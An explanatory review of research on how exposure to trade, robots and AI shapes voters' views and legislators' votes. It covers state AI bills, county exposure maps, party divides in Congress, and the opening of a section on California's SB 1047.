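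In an experiment reported in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit 2022), 2,977 Americans read a newspaper-style story about a food manufacturer laying off 20 percent of its workers. One version gave no cause for the layoffs, and another said that machines would take over part of the production. Mentioning machines did not change average support for retraining and financial aid, for taxing and regulating firms, or for tariffs and immigration limits. All three effects were within 0.04 standard deviations of zero, and the experiment was large enough to detect an effect of 0.13 standard deviations.

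Readers who learned about the machines worried more about American jobs, but not about their own. The share who thought firms were justified in automating also rose by 4.2 percentage points, from 35.7 percent, which suggests that people see layoffs caused by machines as a normal part of business.

People who said they had already lost a job to robots or foreign competition were more likely than others to support tariffs and immigration limits when the story gave no cause, but not when it named machines. This subgroup result deserves less weight than the averages, but it suggests that naming the cause can reduce blame on foreigners without shifting any of it to robots.

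Another experiment found nearly the opposite. *Restrict foreigners, not robots* (Wu 2023) found that hearing about technological displacement made Republicans want tighter limits on immigration and Democrats want higher tariffs. Each party's supporters chose a target they already disliked, so an average across all respondents could easily hide both reactions. Most respondents were still reluctant to restrict technology, although Ladreit notes that the experiment did raise demand for limits on companies' use of it. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* likewise finds little general support for slowing the adoption of technology at work, but more among people who are worried about it.

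The experiments that found no effect may not have made participants fear for their own jobs. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked about 4,300 American workers how likely they were to lose their own jobs to robots or AI. They found that this fear changes policy preferences and makes workers more likely to say they would join a union. A story about a food factory may be too remote to have the same effect.

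### Why Congress left robots alone

Politicians did little to help voters connect automation with the decline of manufacturing. Clinton was the only major presidential candidate in 2016 to acknowledge automation as a challenge, and her campaign website mentioned it just six times. Trump's senior advisers rejected the idea that automation had caused the decline. Foreigners are easier to blame, because a politician can promise a tariff or a wall, while few voters want to give up a technology they find useful.

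Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) point out that a better safety net could help factory workers whether they lost their jobs to machines or imports. Yet even politicians who favor more generous transfers also tend to want a retreat from globalization. In their account, trade shocks raise demand for tariffs, whereas automation shocks raise demand for redistribution. If so, legislators could respond to robots through ordinary disputes over taxes and benefits, without any bill that mentions robots.

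Robots may also have reduced the pressure on Congress by keeping people from voting. In *Robots, China and Polls*, Chugunova, Juanmarti and colleagues (2021) used European robot adoption as an instrument and found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered turnout in presidential elections by 0.64 percentage points. They estimate that robots reduced the number of votes cast nationally by about 720,000 over each eight-year period. Chinese imports did not lower turnout.

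In a survey experiment, Chugunova and colleagues attributed hypothetical layoffs to imports, new technology or reorganization. Respondents considered trade and automation shocks equally important, but they saw automation as more inevitable and the federal government as less able to deal with it. They also agreed more strongly that the problem deserved political attention, so they were more resigned than indifferent.

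The contrast with trade suggests that local exposure changes votes on a subject only if someone names that subject as the cause. Politicians and voters blamed China for factory closures, and members from hard-hit districts changed their votes on trade. Hardly anyone blamed robots, and exposure to them seems to have affected members' general ideology, if it had any effect. This is an inference from two cases that differ in other ways. For example, Congress already had tariffs to vote on, and the firms that buy robots are local employers with influence over their representatives. The experiments also suggest that naming the cause isn't enough when people think the employer did nothing wrong, the government can't help or their own job is safe.

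At least the last of these beliefs may be weaker for AI. *What is Work For?* (2026) found that 40 percent of white-collar workers thought AI or automation was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers.

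## The first state AI bills, 2018 to 2022

Research on imports and robots can only suggest how legislators might vote on AI. The first systematic evidence on AI bills comes from state legislatures, which were regulating particular uses of AI while Congress mostly left the subject alone. This evidence covers bills from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and none of it establishes causation.

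### The bills and the votes

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) starts with a National Conference of State Legislatures database that listed 181 AI bills from 2018 to August 2022, of which 27 became law. The researchers then searched for roll calls on final passage. The paper's text describes more than 1,700 individual votes on 32 roll calls, but its models use 3,003 votes. The lower figure may cover only consumer-protection bills, which account for 1,710 of the 3,003.

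Two coders sorted the bills. They counted a bill as consumer protection if its language aimed to protect the public from misuse of AI or to promote equal opportunity, as Colorado's 2022 rules on facial recognition did. Parinandi and colleagues associate the remaining bills, such as a Utah plan for universities and companies to work together on AI, with economic development. That group is a catch-all, though, and includes a Texas cybersecurity bill that encouraged state agencies to consider using AI.

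The list of enacted laws in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) puts some bills about job losses under consumer protection, including California's AB 485, which required local agencies to report on jobs lost to AI, and Illinois's HB 645, which created a task force on the future of work. The paper's results for consumer protection therefore combine bills about jobs with bills about biased algorithms, and can't show whether legislators treated the two differently.

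### Party, ideology and the missing districts

The table gives the estimated change in a legislator's probability of voting yes, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The ideology scores run from about −3 to 3, and higher scores are more conservative.

| | All AI bills | Consumer-protection bills | Other AI bills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Republican rather than Democrat | −5.0 (2.1) | −15.8 (2.9) | 1.8 (2.8) |
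| One point more conservative | −7.4 (0.9) | −8.5 (1.2) | −1.7 (1.3) |
| State unemployment one point higher | 2.6 (0.9) | 6.0 (5.4) | 1.3 (1.0) |
| Number of votes | 3,003 | 1,710 | 1,293 |

Party and ideology both mattered in votes on consumer-protection bills, but neither made a clear difference on other bills. Even the consumer-protection bills usually passed easily once they reached a final vote. Parinandi and colleagues estimated that a Democrat had a 99.8 percent chance of voting yes on them and a Republican had an 84 percent chance.

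AI votes also became more partisan. At first they divided the parties less than votes on other subjects did, but by 2022 they divided them more, on average. There were only 32 roll calls over four years, so a few contentious bills could account for much of that rise.

The models include no data on legislators' districts. For each legislator, they include party, ideology, chamber and whether the member sat on a relevant committee. The economic variables describe the whole state or country, and Donald Trump's vote share is also a statewide figure. A member from Silicon Valley and a member from a farming district near Fresno therefore have identical economic figures. If members from exposed districts voted differently, the models would leave the difference unexplained or attribute it to party or ideology. The study therefore can't show whether what Feigenbaum and Hall found for trade also holds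 for AI.

### Why hard times went with fewer AI laws

States with higher unemployment were less likely to pass AI laws, and states passed fewer when national inflation was high. The table shows the estimates for these conditions and for Democratic control of state government, again with standard errors in brackets. The last row comes from the article's supplement, *Investigating the Politics and Content of U.S. State Artificial Intelligence Legislation*.

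| Outcome | State unemployment | National inflation | Unified Democratic control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passing a first AI law | −1.04 (0.51) | −2.51 (0.61) | 2.19 (1.23) |
| Passing any AI law, including later ones | −0.93 (0.42) | −1.31 (0.38) | 1.79 (0.94) |
| Introducing an AI bill | −0.41 (0.15) | −0.70 (0.36) | 0.02 (0.79) |
| How far AI bills advanced | −0.39 (0.15) | −1.50 (0.41) | 0.83 (0.44) |

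The estimates are changes in log odds. The −1.04 in the first row means that each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with about 65 percent lower odds of passing a first AI law.

Parinandi and colleagues suggest that lawmakers worried that working on AI policy during a recession would make them seem inattentive to people out of work, since voters might think AI destroys jobs. The researchers present this explanation as plausible and ask for more research on the mechanism.

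Their explanation works better for bills that promote AI than for bills that restrict it. A legislator who fears voters' anger about jobs might gain from limiting AI during a recession, or from ordering a study of job losses, but the models of AI laws group all these bills together. The roll calls don't fit the explanation well either. Higher unemployment was associated with more yes votes across all AI bills, although the association disappears once the model controls for differences between individual bills. Parinandi and colleagues think legislators may value AI bills in hard times but wait for the economy to recover before passing them. Or perhaps only bills with broad support reached a final vote in bad years.

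The dates of the laws suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the pandemic sharply raised unemployment in 2020 and also disrupted the legislatures. Jacobson and colleagues, who use a narrower definition of an AI law, list eight from 2019, two from 2020, seven from 2021 and two from 2022. Ballotpedia (2020) reported in April 2020 that 25 legislatures had suspended their sessions, and most had put ordinary business on hold before adjourning, according to Lays, in *I've never seen anything like this*. At least 15 states introduced AI measures in 2020, but only Massachusetts and Utah passed any, according to Route Fifty's *Regulate AI?* (2023). Many AI bills would probably have failed that year even if no legislator had connected AI with jobs.

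The inflation result is weaker evidence. Every state has the same inflation figure in a given year, so the estimate can't show that states with faster-rising prices passed fewer AI laws. Inflation was high at the end of the period, and the data stop in August 2022, before California's legislature finished its session. Texas and a few other states also hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, which would tend to reduce the number of laws in 2020 and 2022. The models account for a steady trend over time but not for unusual years.

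Comparing states within a single year would be a better test. If the states with the highest unemployment in 2021 passed the fewest AI laws that year, neither the legislative calendar nor a nationwide disruption could easily explain it. The comparison would still only show a pattern among states, since it wouldn't measure differences between districts.

### Did Democratic states pass more AI laws?

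Researchers have described the article's finding on Democratic control in conflicting ways. According to its introduction, Democratic governments were more likely to adopt AI policies, and Parinandi repeated this in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025). Jacobson and colleagues, however, cite the article as finding that unified party government does not appear to explain which states passed laws.

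The estimates are too imprecise to be conclusive, but they give weak evidence that unified Democratic control helped AI bills to pass and no evidence that it led legislators to introduce more of them. Taken literally, the table's estimate of 2.19 means that such control multiplied the odds of passing a first AI law by about nine. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from odds 20 percent lower to about 100 times higher, and the result is significant only at the 10 percent level. The estimated effect on introducing bills is practically zero.

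### What legislators said in a survey

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators to follow up an earlier email experiment on legislators' interest in AI. Only 129 offices in 44 states answered, about 2 percent, and none were in California or Texas. Republicans made up 65 percent of respondents but 54 percent of all state legislators. Those who answered were probably also more interested in AI than those who did not.

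In this small sample, Democrats and Republicans agreed more about AI's risks than about how to address them. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. Sixty-five percent of all respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67 percent of Democrats wanted formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans.

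Fewer legislators were worried about automation. In the survey, 30 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks of AI that automates labor outweighed the benefits. The sample had only about 43 Democrats, so the gap between the parties could easily be due to chance. The low figures for both parties make it less likely that legislators held back AI laws out of their own concern about jobs, although they could still have feared what voters thought.

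The survey also asked legislators whether they represented a rural area, a small city, a suburb or a large city, but Jacobson and colleagues mainly compare answers by party. Neither study describes districts in more detail.

### Subsystem shopping

Established areas of policy, such as insurance or policing, have their own committees, lobbyists and familiar arguments. Political scientists call each such area a policy subsystem. AI was too new to have one, so supporters of an AI bill had some choice about where to place it. Jacobson and colleagues call choosing the existing area that gives the supporters' goal the best chance subsystem shopping. A bill on facial recognition could be about policing, where the parties have fixed positions, or about privacy in schools, where they may not.

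Idaho's HB 118 of 2019 concerned software that helps courts decide which defendants to release before trial. The American Bail Coalition, the trade group for companies that insure bail bonds, was central to drafting the bill. Those companies would lose business if courts released more defendants without bail. Civil liberties advocates supported the bill because of concerns about racial bias. The ACLU of Idaho's *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019) warned that such bias in the software kept more people of color in jail before trial.

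The bill originally required the tools to be free of bias, as MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools* also reported. One Republican legislator denied that the tools had this bias, and a representative of defense lawyers argued that money bail was the real unfairness. The bill narrowly got out of committee. Its Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then dropped the bias requirement and focused on opening the tools to public inspection. A witness from the ACLU also described a lawsuit over an algorithm that Idaho had used in Medicaid decisions, which made the bill seem to be about government technology in general rather than crime. According to the Idaho Legislature, the House passed the bill 66–2 and the Senate 33–0, and the House then passed the amended version 60–0.

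AI threatened bail companies, but they did not oppose a law on it, and they could win Republican support for regulation. Jacobson and colleagues argue that disrupted industries like this one had an advantage in these years because they already had lobbyists and contacts, while many AI developers were new to state politics. The bail case is evidence that an organized industry influenced a bill. It doesn't show that local exposure influenced votes, because the study doesn't report where bail companies operated and there were almost no dissenting votes.

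A 2019 Illinois bill required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews and to get their consent. Two of the three witnesses who registered support in one House committee represented the Chamber of Commerce, and the bill passed with votes from both parties. A 2021 amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. A small group of Republicans voted against it, even though it had no enforcement provisions. Both bills concerned fairness in hiring, not job losses, so support for them is little evidence of how legislators would treat automation.

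Colorado is the most useful comparison, because nearly the same legislators voted on two AI bills a year apart. In 2021 they considered a bill to stop insurers from using data and algorithms in ways that discriminate by race and other traits. Fourteen insurance and business witnesses opposed it or wanted major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. All 25 sponsors were Democrats, and the bill passed 41–23 in the House and 19–13 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021). Jacobson and colleagues describe the result as a party-line vote.

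In 2022 the same legislature restricted facial recognition in law enforcement and public schools. Six academics supported the bill, and only two witnesses opposed it, one from Clearview AI and one from a security industry association. The police chiefs' association wanted a pause on new purchases until there were rules. This time the Republicans split, and some vocal opponents of the insurance bill voted yes.

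These Republicans' districts had hardly changed economically in a year, so a fixed level of local AI exposure can't explain why they voted differently. But the bills may have affected different local interests, since most districts have insurance agents and few are likely to have a company that makes facial recognition software. The bills also differed in subject, remedy and witnesses, so the comparison can't show that placing facial recognition partly under education won Republican votes. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only laws that passed, which excludes cases where the same tactics failed.

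### How much applies in 2026

State AI legislation has grown greatly since the period these studies cover, and in 2025 Parinandi called the 2018–2022 study "already dated." The Wilder School at Virginia Commonwealth University counts 888 state AI bills from 2019 to 2024. States enacted 159 AI laws in 2025 and another 109 by July 1, 2026 (Brennen 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*).

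The parties still differ little in how often they pass AI laws. By July 2026, 69 percent of states under full Democratic control and 61 percent of those under full Republican control had enacted an AI law that year. The parties differ more over which laws they pass, and some of those differences fit Jacobson and colleagues' account. Brennen reports that broad protections against algorithmic discrimination nearly collapsed in 2026, and that Colorado cut back its own law. Yet at least six new state laws restricted health insurers' use of AI, including laws in Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington. So regulating AI in insurance does not always divide the parties, and in Colorado in 2021 the dispute over racial discrimination may have divided them more than the regulation itself.

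Democratic states now also introduce more AI bills, according to Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*. Parinandi and colleagues found that in the earlier years, states with more Trump voters were less likely to introduce AI bills, but Democratic control of the state government made no clear difference. In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined 386 bills from 2025 and found that rich, Democratic-leaning states were one group where AI bills tended not to pass. They speculate that powerful technology companies persuade legislators there to slow the bills. That would be an effect of the local economy, but their data also describe whole states and can't show whether legislators from technology districts caused the delays.

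Neither of the early studies tests how legislators respond to catastrophic risk. The survey covered police software, autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, but not loss of control over AI. In the Niskanen Center interview, Parinandi said that policymakers were treating AI as "a fairly normal policy problem" and had set aside its wider social effects. Parinandi expected this to change as job losses reached white-collar workers, who have more money and political influence than the factory workers hurt by earlier shocks. If so, legislators from prosperous districts with many office workers could be among the first to respond to AI's effects on jobs.

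## Where AI exposure is concentrated and how it overlaps with party

Chinese imports and industrial robots hit manufacturing areas hardest, many of them in the Midwest and South. In 2019 researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, expected AI to repeat that pattern and to affect rural areas heavily. According to AEI, another think tank, the Brookings researchers had extrapolated from computer use and automation between 1980 and 2016. But generative AI, which produces text, code and images, has proved most useful for office work. Indeed Hiring Lab, a job site's research arm, scored the major metropolitan areas and found that technology and knowledge hubs were the most exposed and areas that rely on hands-on work were the least.

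*The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) points out that studies of trade and robots generally found Republican-voting areas to be more exposed. AI exposure, by contrast, tends to be higher in Democratic-voting areas, and Democrats in Congress are also more critical of AI than Republicans are. It is therefore hard to tell whether members are responding to their districts or following their party.

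### Mapping exposure by county

*The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, Brookings, June 2026) provides the most detailed map of AI exposure and party. It uses occupation scores from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic breaks each occupation into tasks and counts a task if a language model could help people do it at least twice as fast and people already use Claude for it often enough at work. Tasks that Claude completes with little human input get full weight, and tasks that people do together with Claude get half.

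Suppose Claude automates 40 percent of an office job's tasks, assists with 20 percent and isn't used for the other 40 percent. Assisted tasks count half, so the job's score is 40 + 10, or 50 percent. Muro and colleagues average the scores of all local occupations, weighted by employment. If a tenth of a county's workers have this job and everyone else's job scores 10 percent, the county's exposure is 14 percent.

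The measure counts automated uses double because Anthropic expects them to predict effects on jobs better. The evidence for the measure as a whole is modest. For every 10 additional points of exposure, the government projects 0.6 points less job growth in an occupation from 2024 to 2034. A score based only on what language models could do shows no such relationship. But the government's projections are forecasts, so this result doesn't show that the measure predicts actual job losses.

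Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, although Donald Trump won most counties nationwide. Those 62 hold 75 percent of the 100 counties' population and include Manhattan, San Francisco, Santa Clara County in Silicon Valley and King County around Seattle. Exposure is between 13 and 17 percent in Massachusetts, New York, California and the Washington, D.C. area, and between 10 and 11 percent in Nevada, Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota, which all voted for Trump. But Trump also won Arizona and Georgia, which are among the 15 most exposed states.

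Muro and colleagues present this as a correlation that comes from where office workers live. They don't claim that AI exposure makes people vote Democratic, and they note that education and other long-standing factors clearly matter. The differences between states are also small, with even the least exposed state having more than half the exposure of the most exposed. That leaves less variation in exposure to explain legislators' votes than there was when imports closed factories in some districts but not in others.

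Individual workers differ even less by party. Bloom and Makridis matched survey respondents to another exposure index, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures what language models could do in each occupation. In late 2025 the average was 0.459 for Democrats and 0.433 for Republicans. Education and industry accounted for most of this gap. In early 2026, 30.1 percent of Democrats used AI frequently at work, compared with 25 percent of Republicans, but the difference was insignificant once Bloom and Makridis controlled for education.

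### A different measure moves the map

Anthropic's scores depend on what people use Claude for, which is often programming. Computer programmers have the highest score, 75 percent, which raises the exposure of places with many software firms. Brookings notes elsewhere that several clerical occupations rank low on current use of AI but high on potential exposure. Office and administrative work gets 90 percent in the capability scores that Anthropic started from, close to the 94 percent for computing and mathematics.

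*Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) measures exposure by what AI can do and also estimates which workers could cope with losing their jobs. Its index of adaptive capacity combines savings, age, transferable skills and the density of the local labor market. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million have above-average capacity to adapt, including many software developers and lawyers. Another 6.1 million have both high exposure and low capacity. Most of them work in clerical and administrative jobs, and 86 percent are women.

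The places with the most vulnerable workers differ from those on the county map. San Jose and Seattle have many exposed workers who could probably find other work. The highest shares of workers who could not are in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie in Wyoming, Stillwater in Oklahoma, Frankfort in Kentucky and Carson City in Nevada. Wyoming and Nevada are near the bottom of the ranking by Muro and colleagues. Manning and colleagues don't compare their results with election returns, but several of these places are in heavily Republican states. If legislators respond to the hardship AI could cause rather than to how much local work it can do, the exposure that influences them may be less concentrated in Democratic areas, or not concentrated there at all.

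### AI hiring and the 2024 election

Some places gain jobs from AI. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affected presidential voting in 2,715 counties between 2020 and 2024. It uses millions of online job advertisements to find vacancies that asked for AI skills. Its theory concerns labor-market tightness, the number of vacancies per unemployed person, but the number of job seekers cancels out of the part due to AI. In practice, the paper therefore measures the change in AI's share of vacancies. It calculates this change for each occupation in a county and weights it by the occupation's share of the county's jobs in 2009.

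An increase of one standard deviation, roughly one more AI vacancy per thousand, raised the Democratic share of the vote by 3.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.2 to 4.6). Democrats lost the 2024 election, but by this estimate they did better in counties where AI hiring grew faster than in similar counties where it grew more slowly.

Antoniades and colleagues propose two explanations for the AI effect. The first is economic voting, in which people reward the president's party for a strong local economy. In counties where Republicans had won more than 70 percent of the vote, the effect was about 5 points in the Democrats' favor. Survey data suggest that it was driven by moderates and independents, who reported less unemployment and a better economy. The second is a change in who lives in a county. In Democratic strongholds, where the effect was about 2 points, AI hiring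 coincided with a growing share of educated residents, who tend to vote Democratic.

Economic voting helped Democrats because Joe Biden was president, so in elections under Trump the same boom should help Republicans. But an influx of graduates would probably still favor Democrats.

The causal claim is weaker than in the trade studies, which used other countries' imports to isolate changes that began in China. Antoniades and colleagues use each county's own change in AI vacancies, so anything that attracts both AI employers and Democratic voters could bias the result. They rely on the surprise of ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and control for factors including education, the pandemic, imports and robots. Their measure also passes a check on the 2016 and 2020 elections, before companies had widely adopted AI. Still, one extra vacancy per thousand seems too small to move more than three votes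 in a hundred by itself. The extra vacancies are more plausibly a sign that the whole local economy was growing, which is also how Antoniades and colleagues interpret them.

The data also count jobs where people work, even though people vote where they live. The paper is unclear about which counties changed hands. Its main table shows that AI hiring made Democrats 6.4 points more likely to flip a county, but its discussion of closely divided counties describes flips from Democrats to Republicans.

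Demand for AI skills and the risk of displacement are different kinds of exposure, though they often occur in the same places. One company in Santa Clara County may compete for machine-learning engineers while another stops hiring junior programmers. Anthropic's research is consistent with both happening at once. It found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations since late 2022, but workers aged 22 to 25 had become about 14 percent less likely to start jobs in them, though this result was barely statistically significant.

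A legislator might want to protect the first company and help the people the second no longer hires. A study that includes only one of these exposures will partly measure the effect of the other. Unlike exposure to imports and robots, AI hiring is not concentrated in the Rust Belt. Antoniades and colleagues find that counties hit by those earlier shocks tended to have no more AI hiring than other counties, and often less. This at least makes it easier to separate the effects of AI hiring from those of the earlier damage to manufacturing.

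### What voters think of the risk to jobs

Democrats worry more than Republicans about losing work to AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 adults from February and March 2026. Among those with jobs, 50 percent of Democrats, 41 percent of independents and 32 percent of Republicans were at least somewhat worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI.

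That 18-point gap between the parties looks too large to come only from occupation, since Democrats and Republicans have similar average exposure. The timing also suggests another cause. When Bloom and Makridis asked workers whether technology or AI was likely to eliminate their job within five years, the parties' answers were statistically indistinguishable through 2025 but 4.2 points apart by early 2026. Workers can't have sorted themselves into different occupations that quickly. AI may have begun to threaten jobs that Democrats tend to hold, or Democrats may have heard more warnings from politicians and media they trust. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, likewise finds that beliefs about who wins and loses from AI already divide along party lines.

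Worry about jobs does not readily turn into demands on legislators. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults a forecast that AI would replace workers in many occupations by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave them no date. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), nearer dates generally did not make people more worried or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or retraining. Taken together, the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment but did not change policy preferences. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast on its own significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because it was more believable. People might take a near date more seriously now that AI agents do much more office work than they did in early 2024.

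In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) got a larger response when they presented AI as a political issue. In October and November 2024, they showed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy either a statement from a fictitious politician or no statement. Of those who saw no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. A pessimistic statement about jobs raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

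The optimistic statement and a balanced one made people about 3 points less willing to sign any petition on AI, while the pessimistic statement, the one closest to a legislator's warning about layoffs, had no significant effect. The paper's title says that politicizing AI reduces the potential for mobilization, which is therefore true of only some of the statements. Only about 3 percent of participants actually signed a petition, and the effects on policy preferences had disappeared when the researchers surveyed some of the participants again a couple of months later. A legislator could reasonably conclude that voters want action on AI but won't punish legislators who fail to act.

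Reading these statements generally had a moderating effect, but among people in occupations with high AI exposure, it made choices between the optimistic and pessimistic petitions more polarized. If the same happens outside a survey, campaigns about AI could divide voters most in the districts where AI affects the most work.

### How members of Congress divide

In June 2026 the Washington news outlet NOTUS published a classification of members of Congress by their attitude to AI. The journalist Anusha Mathur found enough material to classify 256 members, although the article's party totals add up to 255. Nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were generally critical of AI and fewer than 15 percent were generally positive. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive and fewer than 15 percent were critical. The rest of the members in both parties were mixed.

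Mathur acknowledges that the method was subjective. Members usually counted as critical if they sponsored a bill for stronger safeguards or made a skeptical statement, and as positive if they argued for deregulation to advance AI. A member who thinks AI is enormously useful could therefore count as critical for sponsoring a safety bill. Since Democrats are generally more willing to regulate business, part of the gap may reflect their views on regulation rather than on AI.

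Members also influenced the result, because Mathur emailed all of them to ask whether they agreed with their category. Mathur moved about a dozen Democrats out of the critical group, in many cases after their staff insisted that their views were more nuanced. Representative Dave Min of California, for example, had warned of "a revolution on our hands" if politicians didn't prepare for AI. After he sent a statement that also praised innovation, Mathur reclassified him as mixed. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to very positive. The original count would have shown an even wider party gap.

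The split is much sharper in Congress than among voters. In the Annenberg survey, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The survey and the NOTUS categories measure different things, but the contrast suggests that many Republican members are more favorable to AI than their voters. Mathur's interviews suggest Trump's influence, competition with China and a general dislike of regulation as reasons. Democrats mentioned local concerns more often. Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine, for example, imagined constituents who had lost their jobs asking, "what the hell are you doing about me?"

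### Separating exposure from party

Democrats' greater skepticism may reflect exposure, because they represent more of the places where AI can do a lot of the work. It may also reflect party, because Democrats tend to favor regulation, have close ties to unions and oppose a president whom technology companies have courted. In a hypothetical Congress with 100 members from each party, Democrats hold 80 of the 100 seats with high AI exposure, and Republicans hold 80 of the 100 with low exposure. Democrats would be more skeptical overall under either explanation, so we can't distinguish the explanations from the overall split alone.

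| Share of members critical of AI | If only exposure matters | If only party matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats, high exposure | 60% | 52% |
| Democrats, low exposure | 20% | 52% |
| Republicans, high exposure | 60% | 28% |
| Republicans, low exposure | 20% | 28% |
| All Democrats | 52% | 52% |
| All Republicans | 28% | 28% |

The last two rows are identical in both columns, so only a test within each party can tell the two explanations apart.

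Exposure alone is unlikely to explain the gap of about 45 points that NOTUS found between the parties. In the example, the share of members in exposed seats differs by 60 points between the parties, and exposure makes a member 40 points more likely to be critical. This produces a party gap of 0.6 × 40, or 24 points. Even if exposure made a member 50 points more likely to be critical, a very large effect, the parties' shares of exposed seats would have to differ by 90 points to produce the gap NOTUS found. Party probably accounts for much of the split, but exposure could still explain some of the differences within either party.

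Evidence from other countries also suggests that legislators' views of AI depend heavily on party. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, searched more than 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments, including the US House, between January 2023 and April 2026. They used an AI model to identify and code 5,317 speeches about AI and work, and checked its coding against human readers' coding. Among speeches that expressed a clear view, roughly nine in ten from radical-left parties described AI as a threat to workers, while about 80 to 86 percent of those from liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity.

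Chueri and Törnberg emphasize that radical-right parties praise AI even though workers at risk from automation often vote for them. Much of the research on those voters concerns older kinds of automation, and generative AI affects different jobs, so this is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that economic exposure shapes parties' positions. Liberal parties may be the better test because they often rely on educated urban voters, whose jobs have high AI exposure, yet they too mostly present AI as an opportunity. Governing parties were also more positive about AI than opposition parties, even after accounting for ideology, so some of the Democrats' skepticism might fade if they won back the White House.

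However, the study compares parties and does not measure exposure in legislators' constituencies. No study published in 2026 appears to have run the within-party test on Congress. Researchers could convert the county scores into district scores, then compare how members of the same party voted in roll calls solely about AI. They would need separate measures of AI hiring, displacement risk and workers' capacity to adapt.

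Education would be the hardest factor to separate from AI exposure, because districts with many graduates usually have high exposure too. One solution is to compare districts that are equally educated but have different jobs. Teachers have degrees but are less exposed than people who can do all their work remotely, so a district with many schools and hospitals could be compared with one that has many software and finance jobs. If technical districts tend to elect technical people, a researcher could also mistake a member's expertise for the effect of the local economy. According to *What Washington Says About AGI*, three of the members most committed to AI safety have technical training, including Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, who used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s.

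Competitive suburbs would be the most informative places to study, because import competition changed trade votes most in competitive seats. Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University calls a group of highly exposed suburbs the "Wired Belt". Fortune (2026) reports that their voters tend to lean Democratic but moved to the right in 2024. Neither party has an established advantage on AI with the public. In a March 2026 NBC News poll cited in *AI is primarily a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026), 20 percent of Americans thought Republicans would handle AI better and 19 percent thought Democrats would. A vote to restrict AI by a Republican from a Wired Belt suburb, against the party's usual position, would be better evidence of local influence than the same vote by a Democrat from San Francisco.

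## California's frontier AI safety bill and the districts of the technology industry

Of all the kinds of local economic exposure, technology jobs should make legislators most cautious about regulating AI. California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 is a good test of this because it dealt almost entirely with catastrophic risk, and many of the companies it would have regulated, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, have their headquarters in San Francisco or Silicon Valley. If technology jobs drive votes on AI safety, Democrats from that region should have opposed the bill more often than other Democrats. Those in Congress did, but those in the state legislature were barely more likely to oppose it. This account covers only one episode, so it can show who took which side but can't establish why.

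### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represented San Francisco in the state Senate, introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. According to CalMatters (2024), it also covered developers who spent $10 million modifying one. Encode Justice, one of three advocacy groups that sponsored the bill, wrote that no model of this size was yet public.

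The official Senate analysis, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), sets out the developer's duties. Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against hackers, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or help cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the state attorney general could sue. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers, but it did nothing for workers whom AI might replace.

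Wiener narrowed the bill in August after talks with the industry. According to Tech Policy Press (2024), the amendments removed criminal penalties for perjury, dropped a planned regulatory agency and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance". Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* reports that changes to the bill followed suggestions from Anthropic.

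### How Democrats voted

The Senate passed an early version of the bill 32–1 in May. The Assembly passed the final version 48–16 on August 28, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), and the Senate accepted it 30–9 the next day. Only three Republicans in the two chambers voted yes in August. The table divides the Democrats by region.

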